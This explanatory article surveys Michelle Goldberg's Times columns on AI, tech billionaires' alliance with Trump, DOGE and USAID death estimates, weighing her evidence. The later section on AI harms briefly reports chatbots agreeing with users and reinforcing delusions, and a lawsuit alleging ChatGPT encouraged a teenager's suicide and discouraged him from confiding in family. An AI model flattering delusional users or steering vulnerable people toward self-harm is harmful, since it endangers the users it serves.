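# Michelle Goldberg's columns on AI, tech billionaires and politics

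## Who is Michelle Goldberg, and what has she written about AI?

Michelle Goldberg (born 1975) is an American journalist and author who has written an opinion column for The New York Times since September 2017. Most of her work concerns American politics, the religious and nationalist right, and women's rights. She began writing about artificial intelligence late in the column's run, and it takes up a small share of her work there. She treats it mainly as a question of political power, asking who builds it, who pays for it, and whether voters can restrain those people. Her writing on AI consists mainly of four columns published between December 2024 and May 2026, and only the last two have AI as their main subject.

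### Career

Goldberg comes from the Buffalo area of New York State, where her father was managing editor of The Buffalo News. She earned her undergraduate degree at the University at Buffalo, and the magazine editor Clay Felker then recruited her to Berkeley, where she earned a master's in journalism. In 1998, during the dot-com boom, she was arts editor of a San Francisco paper. She and her husband "were always trying to talk ourselves into appreciating California", she told the Brooklyn Eagle in 2026. After a year of travel in Asia, they settled in Brooklyn at the end of 2001.

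She became a senior writer at the online magazine Salon in 2002. She later wrote columns for Slate and The Daily Beast, was a senior correspondent for The American Prospect, and spent about two years as a senior contributing writer at The Nation, until September 2015. Most of these publications are liberal or left-wing, and she is open about her own politics.

None of Goldberg's three books is about technology. *Kingdom Coming* (2006) traces the rise of Christian nationalism in the United States. For *The Means of Reproduction* (2009), she reported on the global fight over reproductive rights from countries including India, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Poland. *The Goddess Pose* (2015) is a biography of Indra Devi, the Russian-born teacher who helped bring yoga to the West. Goldberg was on the team that won the 2018 Pulitzer Prize for Public Service for reporting on sexual harassment at work.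 Her PEN World Voices festival biography, *Michelle Goldberg*, also lists a Hillman Prize for opinion and analysis.

### Minority rule and authoritarianism

Goldberg's first Times column, "Tyranny of the Minority", appeared on September 25, 2017. "We have entered a period of minority rule," she wrote. She argued that the Republican Party could govern without winning the most votes because the Electoral College and the Senate give extra weight to small states, and gerrymandering (drawing district lines for partisan advantage) tilts the House of Representatives. Republicans had lost the popular vote but won the presidency twice in 17 years, and she warned that it could happen again.

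In "The Great Capitulation" (December 2024), Goldberg noted in passing that Trump had won the popular vote that year, then turned to the readiness of powerful people to accommodate him, which her 2017 argument had left out. By the time she took up AI, her worry about majorities that cannot get their way had moved from the electoral map to money. She closed "Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?" (2025) by asking whether widespread public hostility to the technology even matters, given the sums behind it. The concern is the same as in 2017, but the mechanism is different, and evidence that the Senate map is biased does little to show that political spending by AI companies works.

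Authoritarianism is the older theme in Goldberg's work. She told the Brooklyn Eagle that she had seen echoes of fascism in the Christian nationalist movement while reporting on it for her 2006 book, and that she has "always thought it was fascism". In her January 2026 column "The Resistance Libs Were Right", she argued that Trump's government now met the last two conditions for being called fascist: a paramilitary force on the streets, comparable to Mussolini's Blackshirts, and a campaign of imperial expansion. The Eagle's profile is admiring (it calls her "something of a political prophet") and includes no one who disputes the fascism label.

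AI does not come up in that interview, which is a fair indication that it is not one of her main concerns. But she uses the same vocabulary when she writes about it. In December 2024 she wrote that Trump was turning the country into an "authoritarian oligarchy", and in *The Generation That Grew Up With A.I. Hates It* (2026) she called the heads of the AI industry "oligarchic". She already had a theory of what was happening to American government before she wrote about the AI companies, and she fitted them into it.

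### What a Times column is

The Times runs its opinion section separately from its newsroom. A columnist there writes under her own name, picks her own subjects and argues for a position. She does not speak for the paper, whose editorial board presents its views in editorials. Goldberg says that her politics inform her work and that she aims to be accurate and fair.

Her best-known lapse from that aim came in the month the Times hired her. In a review of *Blurred Lines*, Vanessa Grigoriadis's book on rape at American colleges, Goldberg wrote that Grigoriadis was unaware of Justice Department figures on sexual assault. Grigoriadis had written about them, and the Times printed a long correction. Goldberg called it "a serious error" but still held that one of the book's main claims was wrong. An error in a book review nine years ago is a reason to check each figure in her AI columns, as one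 would with any columnist, but not to distrust the columns themselves.

Goldberg's two columns on AI run to roughly 900 words each, with no notes, which limits how much she can prove in them. A statistic usually gets a single sentence. She told the Brooklyn Eagle that when choosing subjects, "you have to find small things that stand for the whole". Her example was a Florida congressman she saw as a symbol of what the Republican Party had become.

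All four columns open with a single remark or scene. "The Great Capitulation" opens with a remark by Trump at a press conference, and the column on Elon Musk with one of Musk's posts on X, his social media platform. The December 2025 column opens with a post by Matt Walsh, a right-wing commentator with whom Goldberg agrees about almost nothing else, and the May 2026 column with students booing Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at a graduation ceremony. One scene can't show that something is typical, but in the AI columns she adds other evidence. She follows the booing with a Times poll, a Stanford finding on 30 countries and an interview with Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden. To support Walsh's post, she cites an Emerson College poll of Pennsylvanians and *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

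### The Times's suit against OpenAI

Her employer, the Times, is suing one of the companies she criticizes. It filed the case against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan in December 2023. The Times alleges that they copied millions of its articles without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that the chatbot can reproduce some of those articles nearly word for word. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's consent under American copyright law.

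In her December 2025 column, Goldberg disclosed that the Times has sued OpenAI for allegedly using its articles "without authorization" to train chatbots. The disclosure appears in parentheses, directly after two sentences in which she says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the company into a for-profit business and allied himself with Trump. Her May 2026 column has no such disclosure, but the omission is small because she mentions OpenAI only once, in a line about a Molotov cocktail that someone threw at Altman's home.

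Readers should know that the newspaper that pays Goldberg is seeking damages from a company she attacks. But the suit is about the copying of journalism, which is not one of her complaints. It isn't on her December 2025 list of what AI is ruining, which includes education, the arts, jobs and privacy. When she calls AI a "plagiarism machine", she is referring to students' coursework. She also has reasons to dislike Trump's allies that are unrelated to the suit.

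### The columns

The dates below are those of the original publication in the Times, as nearly as the record fixes them.

- December 16, 2024: "The Great Capitulation", on the rush of executives, media owners and officials to accommodate Trump after his re-election.
- By May 30, 2025: "Elon Musk's Legacy Is Disease, Starvation and Death", on Musk's months in government.
- Last days of December 2025: "Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?", on the damage she attributes to AI and the politicians who might oppose it.
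- May 18, 2026: "The Generation That Grew Up With A.I. Hates It", on the hostility of young Americans to the technology.

Other newspapers reprint Times columns under their own headlines, so the same column often circulates under more than one title. The Daily Herald of Everett, Washington, ran the Musk column on June 6, 2025, a week after readers had begun sharing the original, under the headline *Musk's leaves legacy of disease, starvation and death* [sic]. Anyone counting headlines would count this column twice. The text also differs slightly. The Times version has "DOGE claims it's saved $175 billion", while the Herald spells out the department's name and writes "it has saved".

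The May 2026 column has a second headline, *Why College Grads Are Booing Their Commencement Speakers*, with the same Times date and text. The date for "The Great Capitulation" comes from AlterNet's *'Everyone wants to be my friend'*, a news item that summarized the column and dated it December 16, the day of the press conference it describes. The title of the December 2025 column is the one the Herald used when it reprinted the column on Wednesday, December 31. The original most likely appeared on the 29th or 30th, because Goldberg refers in it to something Senator Bernie Sanders said on television "on Sunday".

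"The Great Capitulation" is about a political shift in Silicon Valley, where a group of investors and executives now known as the tech right moved toward Trump and the Republican Party, most visibly from 2024. Many of them had shunned him in 2016 and 2020. The New York Review of Books traced the change to policy, and in particular to one bullet point in the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to end what it called the Democrats' crackdown on cryptocurrency and to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI.

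Some of the people Goldberg writes about fit this description badly, because they came to Trump only after he had won. The Intercept (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Musk sat in front of the incoming cabinet at Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and that Altman and Tim Cook of Apple also attended. Their attendance is weak evidence that they believed in Trump. Musk had spent heavily to elect him, while Cook runs a company that any president can hurt. Goldberg's terms "tech barons" and "tech billionaires" cover both men, but her name for behaviour like Cook's, the Great Capitulation, implies surrender more than belief.

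The Musk column is about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was never a cabinet department despite its name. Trump created it by executive order on the first day of his second term, and Musk led it for its first months as a drive to cut federal spending and staff. Goldberg writes that it aimed to save a trillion dollars by removing "waste, fraud and abuse". By the end of May 2025, when Musk was leaving, DOGE claimed to have saved $175 billion, and she adds that experts believed the real figure was significantly lower. DOGE also dismantled the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's foreign aid agency, and the column's headline refers to the consequences. The column is relevant to AI because Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI. It gives her view of what happened when a man with that kind of stake in the technology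 was given control of part of the state.

### Gaps in the record, and her broadcasts

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but no Goldberg column on AI from 2023 or early 2024 has turned up. The episode from that period most obviously suited to a political columnist came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within a week. Another Times columnist, Maureen Dowd, wrote about him then. Dowd (2023) contrasted his cheerful manner with Musk's warnings of apocalypse and asked whether anyone should want a sunny disposition in that job. Goldberg later took more interest in Altman's politics than in his temperament.

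By May 2026 she was one of many people writing about AI. In the three days before her column on young people, the Times's opinion section ran pieces by Theo Baker on what AI had done to his college class and by Leif Weatherby on why people keep thinking it is conscious, as well as another by Dowd. No later column of hers on AI has been found, though she was still writing in October 2026, when she attacked Trump and Vice President JD Vance for extending their immigration politics to naturalized citizens.

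Goldberg's longest run in audio was on "The Argument", a weekly Times podcast on which columnists debated the issues of the day. She was a regular from 2018 to 2021, usually opposite the conservative Ross Douthat. Their last episode together, in which each described how the other's arguments had influenced them, came out in February 2021, 21 months before ChatGPT. She is also an on-air contributor to the cable news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC. No transcript or recording has turned up in which she discusses AI on the Times's later opinion podcasts, "Matter of Opinion" and "The Opinions".

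## How does she explain the alliance between tech billionaires and Trump?

In December 2024, Goldberg argued that tech executives were backing Trump partly out of fear and partly because they liked what he offered, including an end to Biden's attempts to regulate them. By June 2025, she thought they had given up more freedom than they had gained. She makes this case in "The Great Capitulation" and in two columns on Musk that don't mention AI.

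### Fear, fashion and resentment

Most of her evidence in the first column comes from incidents in the six weeks after the election. Zuckerberg had suspended Trump's Facebook account after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In November 2024 he stood with his hand on his heart at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, during a recording of the national anthem sung by imprisoned January 6 defendants. Goldberg concedes in *The Great Capitulation* (2024) that it isn't clear he knew what he was listening to. Zuckerberg, Altman and Amazon each pledged a million dollars to the inauguration. When Time magazine named Trump Person of the Year, its owner Marc Benioff, who also runs the software company Salesforce, announced "a time of great promise for our nation".

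She lists these alongside surrenders outside Silicon Valley. ABC News gave $15 million to Trump's future library or museum to settle a defamation suit she considered flimsy, and the head of the FBI agreed to leave before his term was up. Some people, she writes, may lack the stomach for a fight or feel, "not unreasonably", that it's futile, but the tech executives "seem to welcome the new order". Many of them hated "wokeness" (a mostly hostile word for progressive attitudes on race and gender), resented employees who had started making demands, and chafed at Biden's efforts to regulate cryptocurrency and AI. She also describes chief executives who rose by following the spirit of the times and can swap talk of racial equity for a red "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) hat.

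An executive who wanted deregulation and expected to get it from Trump has not capitulated. Goldberg never says how many executives were frightened, pleased, or just following a trend. That matters for predicting what they would do once Trump looked weak, because only the pleased ones have a reason to keep supporting him.

She closes the column with a post on X by Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whom she places at the front of Silicon Valley's move to the right. Andreessen wrote that the individual has a moral right to a fulfilling life "without subordinating to the universal collective", and that "purveyors of abstract guilt" must not steal it. Goldberg had just predicted that something "more ruthless and Nietzschean" would replace the old liberal order, and she uses the post as an example. She concludes that even powerful people who didn't vote for this world can find consolations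 in it. Judging by the post, one of these might be release from any obligation to other people. The ending is effective, but Andreessen had already backed Trump in the election, so his enthusiasm is little evidence of what Cook or Zuckerberg was thinking.

### What DOGE saved

Musk had the chance to act on that creed, and in February 2025 he wrote, "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper." In the first of her two Musk columns, Goldberg judges him by his own standard, the money he saved. She compares the $175 billion that DOGE claimed to have saved with an estimate from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. The nonprofit put the cost of DOGE's firings, rehirings, paid leave and lost productivity at "upward of $135 billion" for the fiscal year, before any legal bills. That leaves savings of at most $40 billion, or 4% of the trillion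 dollars Musk wanted to save.

Goldberg doesn't subtract the $135 billion in costs from the $175 billion in savings. She says only that the savings may not exist and are negligible if they do. Her caution is sensible, because the $175 billion is a running total reported by DOGE itself, while the $135 billion is a forecast for a single year. If anything, she was generous to Musk. The New Republic's *Elon Musk Is an Evil Piece of Garbage* quotes Jessica Riedl of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, who puts the real savings at $2 billion, compared with the $2 trillion Musk first promised to cut. On Riedl's figure, DOGE lost the government more than $130 billion.

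In both of her Musk columns, Goldberg focuses on his character and leaves out DOGE's use of AI, which other Times writers took up. Musk had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy", and he calls people he despises "NPCs", after the video game characters that no player controls. She thinks he either doesn't see most other people as real or sees no point in treating them as if they were. She adds that he took his view of USAID from conspiracy theorists on X when he could have flown to Uganda to see for himself.

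### How many people died

Goldberg's gravest charge is that the destruction of USAID had already killed about 300,000 people, most of them children. The number comes from Brooke Nichols, a mathematical modeler of infectious disease at Boston University, who runs an online tracker of expected deaths. Nobody counted bodies to produce it. Nichols, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid development of an online tracker to communicate the human impact*, explain how they built the HIV part:

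1. They took a projection, from five established models, of how many extra people would die within a year if HIV treatment stopped completely for 90 days.
2. They multiplied it by 47%, the share of HIV programs that the American program PEPFAR (the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief) pays for.
3. They spread the deaths evenly over the year, which gave one adult death every 3.3 minutes, or roughly 159,000 a year.

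The weak point is the assumption that treatment stopped completely. According to Boston University's *Tracking Anticipated Deaths from USAID Funding Cuts* (2025), the tracker went online hours before Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued waivers for life-saving aid, although aid groups and many USAID officials said the administration wasn't honouring them. Nichols and colleagues said they did not know what effect the waivers had or how many patients had actually lost their drugs.

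The tracker also covers tuberculosis, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhea and malnutrition. At the rates Boston University gives, HIV and tuberculosis together would account for fewer than 100,000 deaths by late May 2025, when Goldberg wrote. Most of the 300,000 deaths must come from the other diseases, and the published account of the HIV model doesn't explain how those were estimated. Other researchers did review the calculations. Nichols openly wants "outrage and action", which is a reason to examine her assumptions but doesn't make them wrong.

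Goldberg attributes the estimate properly, but she treats it as settled in the next sentence: "That is what Musk's foray into politics accomplished." She goes too far by presenting a projection as fact and by giving Musk sole credit for a policy that Trump began by executive order on his first day and that Rubio carried through by announcing the mass cancellation of programs.

Rubio told a House hearing that no such deaths had happened. Goldberg counters by quoting Atul Gawande, who ran global health at USAID under Biden and had just been in Kenya. He described a sharp rise in patients with advanced HIV symptoms at the national referral hospital, and refugee camps on the border of South Sudan where people were getting less than 30% of the calories they needed. Gawande is hardly neutral about his old agency, but later evidence supports him.

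The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated deaths from the size of the aid cuts. Its researchers divided the dollars cut by the estimated cost of saving a life, which was $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for food and humanitarian aid. The drop in actual spending implied between 500,000 and a million deaths over the year, and the drop in new commitments implied between 670,000 and 1.6 million. The ranges are wide because the result depends on whether one compares 2025 with 2023 or with 2024. The researchers did not account for other governments that stepped in, as Nigeria did with $200 million, and they assumed that officials cut useful programs as readily as useless ones. They call all such estimates "guesswork" without better data from the ground, but say there is "little doubt many people have died". They cite reports of rising deaths from malnutrition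 in northern Nigeria and Somalia, and from malaria in northern Cameroon.

Devex reported in *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* that Nichols's count had passed 787,000 by February 2026. Longer-term forecasts are less certain. Researchers projected in The Lancet in 2025 that the USAID cuts would cause more than 14 million deaths by 2030, according to GBH's *A year after USAID cuts, local groups say impact on humanitarian work* (2026). A 2026 study that CIDRAP summarized in *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* covered cuts by all donors, yet its central projection was lower, at 9.4 million deaths, with 22.6 million in a severe scenario. Cuts by all donors can't kill fewer people than cuts by one of them, so at least one of those projections is far off. Nichols defended the 14 million figure in The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges 'patently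 absurd' claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, but acknowledged that projections "carry greater uncertainty". The evidence best supports a death toll in the hundreds of thousands, and Rubio's figure of zero isn't credible.

### The price of the bargain

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and within days was trading insults with Trump over the president's spending bill. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Goldberg (2025), in *Musk should be a warning to CEOs aligning with Trump*, built an argument on that post, which runs roughly as follows:

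1. Until Trump's second term, American business leaders could oppose a president without endangering their companies. Musk could say whatever he liked about Biden, and his rocket company SpaceX kept its contracts.
2. Musk may have put this down to his own indispensability. In fact he owed it to liberal democracy and to an impersonal bureaucracy.
3. Tech executives backed Trump to escape regulation, and Musk spent months trying to tear that bureaucracy down.
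4. Without the rule of law a company does well only while its owner pleases the leader. Tesla, Musk's car company, lost about $150 billion in market value in one day of the quarrel.

The executives had therefore, she wrote, "trapped themselves in a posture of deep, even existential submission".

She anticipates the reply that Democrats had hurt the industry too. Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission and Gary Gensler at the Securities and Exchange Commission did annoy it, but she says they were pursuing policy goals, not personal vendettas. She also regards Tesla's loss of customers over Musk's politics as quite different from a president using the state to enforce loyalty. The distinction is a good one, and her whole argument depends on it. A company can comply with a rule it dislikes or fight it in court, but neither helps much against a president's grudge.

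There is plenty of evidence that tech companies depend on the state. Truthdig's *2025: The Year Big Tech Bent the Knee to Trump* lists several cases. Meta paid Trump $25 million over the suspension of his accounts. Apple won an exemption from a 100% tariff on semiconductors after promising to invest another $100 billion in the United States. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China, and the government took a 10% stake in Intel after calling for its chief executive to resign.

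But the industry also benefited. The administration dropped a third of all pending enforcement actions against tech companies, according to a Public Citizen count reported in 404 Media's *Trump Has Dropped a Third of All Government Investigations Into Big Tech*. Goldberg acknowledges that such a regime offers "lots of opportunities for personal enrichment" to people in the leader's good graces, but she doesn't consider that an executive might weigh the gains against the losses and decide the deal was worth it.

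### Andreessen's own reasons

Jeff Bezos came close to saying that tech billionaires allied with Trump to escape regulation. After meeting Trump before the inauguration, he praised the president's "energy around reducing regulation" and offered to help, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech CEOs Cozy Up to Trump*.

Andreessen gave a much longer account in January 2025, a month after Goldberg's column, to her old podcast partner Ross Douthat in *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025). He said that young people had turned against capitalism "in a very fundamental way" and come out as some version of radical Marxist. He also described asking how the government could control AI, which is mostly mathematics. In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, he was told that the state had "classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War" and could do the same again. That story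 rests on his recollection. Still, rebellious employees and the regulation of AI are both on Goldberg's list, and Andreessen, her prime example, confirmed them.

Andreessen thinks the Democrats changed and drove him out, and he blames elite universities for teaching students to hate America. The economist Paul Krugman finds this "completely crazy". His *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats* cites a Brookings Institution survey in which confidence in tech companies collapsed in every group by age, race, education and party, though most of the people in those groups had never attended an elite university. He thinks the Biden administration was trying to treat technology as an ordinary industry, which outraged tech leaders because they consider themselves special. Krugman is persuasive about why the public turned against tech, but the survey can't show that Andreessen is wrong about his own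 employees or about why he changed sides.

### Who paid for it

Goldberg writes about "all the tech oligarchs and business titans" who sided with Trump as if they were a bloc. At first glance, the donations support this. In 2020, 98% of the tech industry's donations went to Democrats, according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, and by late 2025 nearly three-quarters of its political spending was going to Republicans. In 2024, billionaires overall gave Republicans five dollars for every one they gave Democrats, and The New York Times, in *Billionaires Made 19% of Federal Election Campaign Contributions in 2024*, attributed much of that to tech.

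The three-quarters figure comes from *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), a report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the industry regulated. Claypool counted $764.5 million from 13 large donors during the 2024 election cycle and most of 2025. Musk gave nearly half of it, and Jeffrey Yass, an investor in TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and his wife Janine gave another $116 million. The three-quarters figure would be quite different without Musk and the Yasses.

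| Donors counted | Total | Share from Republican-leaning donors |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | $764.5 million | 74% |
| Without Musk | $413.5 million | 52% |
| Without Musk and the Yasses | $297.5 million | 34% |

In the last row, donors who lean Democratic account for 35%, slightly more than the Republicans, and Claypool classes the rest as bipartisan or devoted to a single issue. The list includes no ordinary employees, so it doesn't measure the industry as a whole. Truthdig concluded that most tech capitalists spent more on Kamala Harris than on Trump in 2024, and that Musk tipped the scale toward Trump. Claypool lists Andreessen at $93.6 million, but by The New Republic's count he spent only $5.5 million on electing Trump in 2024.

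The gifts after the election look different. Tech companies and their chiefs gave $21.6 million to the inauguration. Claypool lists 28 donors to the inauguration and to Trump's new White House ballroom, and 17 of them gave exactly $1 million, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Altman and Cook. That so many rivals gave the same amount looks more like payment for access than a show of conviction. So Goldberg was right that the industry rushed to accommodate Trump once he had won. But it did not buy him the presidency, though one of its members tried to.

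### Musk and Trump since the quarrel

In June 2025 Goldberg said it was too early to know whether the break between Musk and Trump would last, and it did not. By August 2026 Musk had committed $100 million to the midterm elections, which Al Bawaba called a "peace offering" in *The $100 Million peace offering that reunited Trump and Musk* (2026). By October he had given $366 million to Republican groups, more than the roughly $290 million he had spent in 2024, as Neal (2026) relayed in *Musk's Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed*. That same month Trump gave the National Medal of Science to Musk, Sergey Brin of Google and the heads of Nvidia and AMD, as PBS News reported in *Trump awards Elon Musk the National Medal of Science, among other awards* (2026). Up to that point, Musk's quarrel with Trump, his donations and his medal had closely fit Goldberg's account.

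Then the Republicans lost Congress. Musk had spent more than $400 million, around half of it on a Texas Senate candidate who lost. *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand after Republicans' midterm election* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on November 18 he told a Times conference that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money and that he was "not MAGA". If Musk were in a posture of existential submission, we would expect him not to dare say this, or to be punished for it. Trump called him "a friend of mine". *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup* (Scribner, 2026) also reports Trump saying that people who veer from MAGA "don't do very well", which can be read as a threat. But no punishment had followed by the next day, and Musk had reportedly been with Trump in China that week.

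A weaker form of Goldberg's argument still holds. Trump's favour was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Musk while Republicans controlled Congress, and became less valuable when they were about to lose control. Democrats were promising to investigate the tech companies' dealings with the administration, and Senator Ruben Gallego responded to Musk's change of heart by saying, "You are still getting a subpoena." Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, had donated to Trump's ballroom and called his business "anti-woke". In November 2026 he said that he had been a Democrat all his life and was willing to back one for president in 2028. Of the motives Goldberg listed in 2024, following the fashion best explains Karp's behaviour.

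## What harm does she think AI does, and does she believe the industry's claims?

Goldberg thinks AI is already making education, art, work and public life worse, and that the companies building it have given people little in return. She grants that it has medical uses, and her worry about jobs assumes that it can do them. She hasn't predicted that it will wipe out humanity. Most of her case against AI is in the first half of her December 2025 column.

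### Her list of harms

Goldberg calls the list "a very partial accounting". It covers:

- education, where AI is a "dubious teaching aid" in class and a "plagiarism machine" outside it
- the arts, both their "economic sustainability" and their "basic humanity"
- jobs, including the "demoralizing AI-clogged morass" that applicants now face
- people's sense of a shared reality, which "slop videos" distort
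- the environment and the price of electricity, because of data centers
- mental health, since chatbots "appear to be inducing psychosis in some users" and in extreme cases encourage suicide
- privacy, as governments and companies use AI for surveillance

Five months later, in *The generation that grew up with AI hates it*, Goldberg added cases in which institutions use AI on people who never asked for it. Grocery stores set prices using shoppers' personal data, and health insurers use AI to decide which treatments to cover. She cites a MarketWatch report on a pilot program in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, in which AI helps decide whether to approve procedures in advance. Some patients waited weeks longer for care. Patients can't opt out of an insurer's software the way a student can decline to cheat with a chatbot, so these are better examples for a writer interested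 in power.

The main benefit she concedes is that AI "may" be better than humans at spotting localized cancers in medical images. The best evidence is for humans and AI working together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with 44% less reading work.

Her two complaints about education should be considered separately. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems, but scored 17% worse than their classmates on an exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127% without the same drop in exam scores. The results support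 her complaint about unsupervised use, but count against dismissing AI entirely as a teaching aid.

### A country song, delusions and electricity bills

Goldberg's evidence about the arts is "the AI country musician who topped a Billboard chart this year". The act, Breaking Rust, reached number one on Country Digital Song Sales in November 2025 with "Walk My Walk". That chart counts only paid downloads, which few people buy any more, and about 3,000 were enough to top it. The song did not top Billboard's main country chart, Hot Country Songs, which also counts streaming and radio play. Musicians may well lose income to AI, but 3,000 downloads don't demonstrate it. Goldberg promises on her Times author page never to leave out "important information that might cut against an argument that I'm making", but she left out the name of the chart, which is information of that kind.

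She is more careful about psychosis, and the evidence supports little more than "appear to be." Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. A plausible mechanism is that chatbots tend to agree with their users, including those who are losing touch with reality. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But any population that large will include some people with psychosis, so the figure can't show what caused their illness.

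Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. In 2026 they reported finding 38 whose use of chatbots seemed to have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots. The study had no comparison group and couldn't show whether a chatbot had made a healthy person ill, so it is better evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness than that they cause it.

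The best-known case involving suicide is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

Her claim that data centers are raising the cost of electricity is largely right for Pennsylvania, the state whose politics she discusses in the same column. PJM, the grid operator there, serves all or part of 13 states and holds auctions that set what power plants are paid to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to $270 for the next year, and to $329, the maximum allowed, for the year beginning June 2026. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the $270 auction to data centers, including some that were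 only forecast. Utilities pass these costs on to households as one part of their bills, and PJM expected the rise to $329 to add 1% to 5% to some customers' bills.

Nationally, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that the states where demand had grown most since 2019 generally had smaller price increases. New customers help pay a grid's large fixed costs. But new demand raises prices when a region runs short of power plants or wires, as PJM has, so Goldberg's sentence is too general.

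### AI and the nuclear bomb

Goldberg anticipates the objection that people have always panicked about new technologies, and admits that such dread often "looks silly or at least overwrought in retrospect". But she argues that AI resembles the nuclear bomb more than the printing press or the assembly line in one important way. Its creators "saw its destructive potential from the start" but were desperate to beat their competitors.

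Her evidence is a 2015 email from Altman to Musk, which she takes from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Hao has reported on AI since 2018 and interviewed OpenAI's leaders for the book, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* (2025). Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he proposed a "Manhattan Project for A.I." In Goldberg's summary, the technology would belong to a nonprofit that supported aggressive government regulation.

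The passage Goldberg quotes shows that Altman thought AI was unstoppable, but it doesn't show a race. She leaves out a sentence that does, which became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Her claim about competition is therefore better supported than her column suggests.

Altman had written on his blog a few months earlier that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That fear of extinction has little to do with the plagiarism, fake videos and electricity bills Goldberg is complaining about. The analogy supports a charge of recklessness, because people who believed they were building something that dangerous built it anyway, but it can't show that the harms she lists will be as bad as she expects.

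An inventor's fear also doesn't prove that an invention is dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody in 2015 could calculate the harm AI would do, even roughly, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project could for a bomb dropped on a city.

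It is also unclear whether Altman meant it. Some critics on the left think executives talk about catastrophe because it serves them. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while the executives get rich. Altman's email was private, so it can't have been public relations, but it was a pitch to Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI. Musk accuses Altman in his lawsuit of preying on that fear. If Musk is right, the email is poor evidence of what Altman foresaw.

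Unlike the Manhattan Project, which answered to an elected government, OpenAI answered to a board it had chosen for itself, and this difference helps Goldberg's case.

### Does she think AI could end humanity?

Goldberg has not said in either of her AI columns whether she thinks AI threatens humanity. She comes closest when she cites an Emerson College poll of Pennsylvanians, in which 71% of respondents thought AI posed a threat to humanity. She uses the poll to show that voters are uneasy, and she neither endorses nor disputes their view. The phrase "a threat to humanity" is also loose enough to cover both a fear of extinction and a fear that people will stop thinking for themselves.

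There is also no known statement by her about "doomers", the usual nickname for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. She does say that Matt Walsh's post "precisely sums up" her view, and Walsh wrote of "sleepwalking into a dystopia" in which AI takes "everything from us". But a dystopia still has people living in it, and her May column does not mention extinction.

Unlike Lennard, she never calls the fear of extinction a distraction. Her bomb analogy is closer to the argument in Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The magazine holds that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it kills everyone, and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power. Like Goldberg, it can use the AI makers' fears against them without having to share those fears. But her columns don't reveal how likely she thinks extinction is,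 or whether she has thought much about it.

### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

The nonprofit that Altman described to Musk was set up, and in November 2023 its board tried to use its authority. On Friday, November 17, it dismissed Altman. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) reproduced the announcement, which said he was "not consistently candid in his communications". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity and that the board made Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them, and within five days Altman was back. The Columbia Journalism Review reviewed theories about the cause of the dismissal, including a technical breakthrough, which several sources doubted, and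 a quarrel among board members involving Helen Toner, who then lost her seat.

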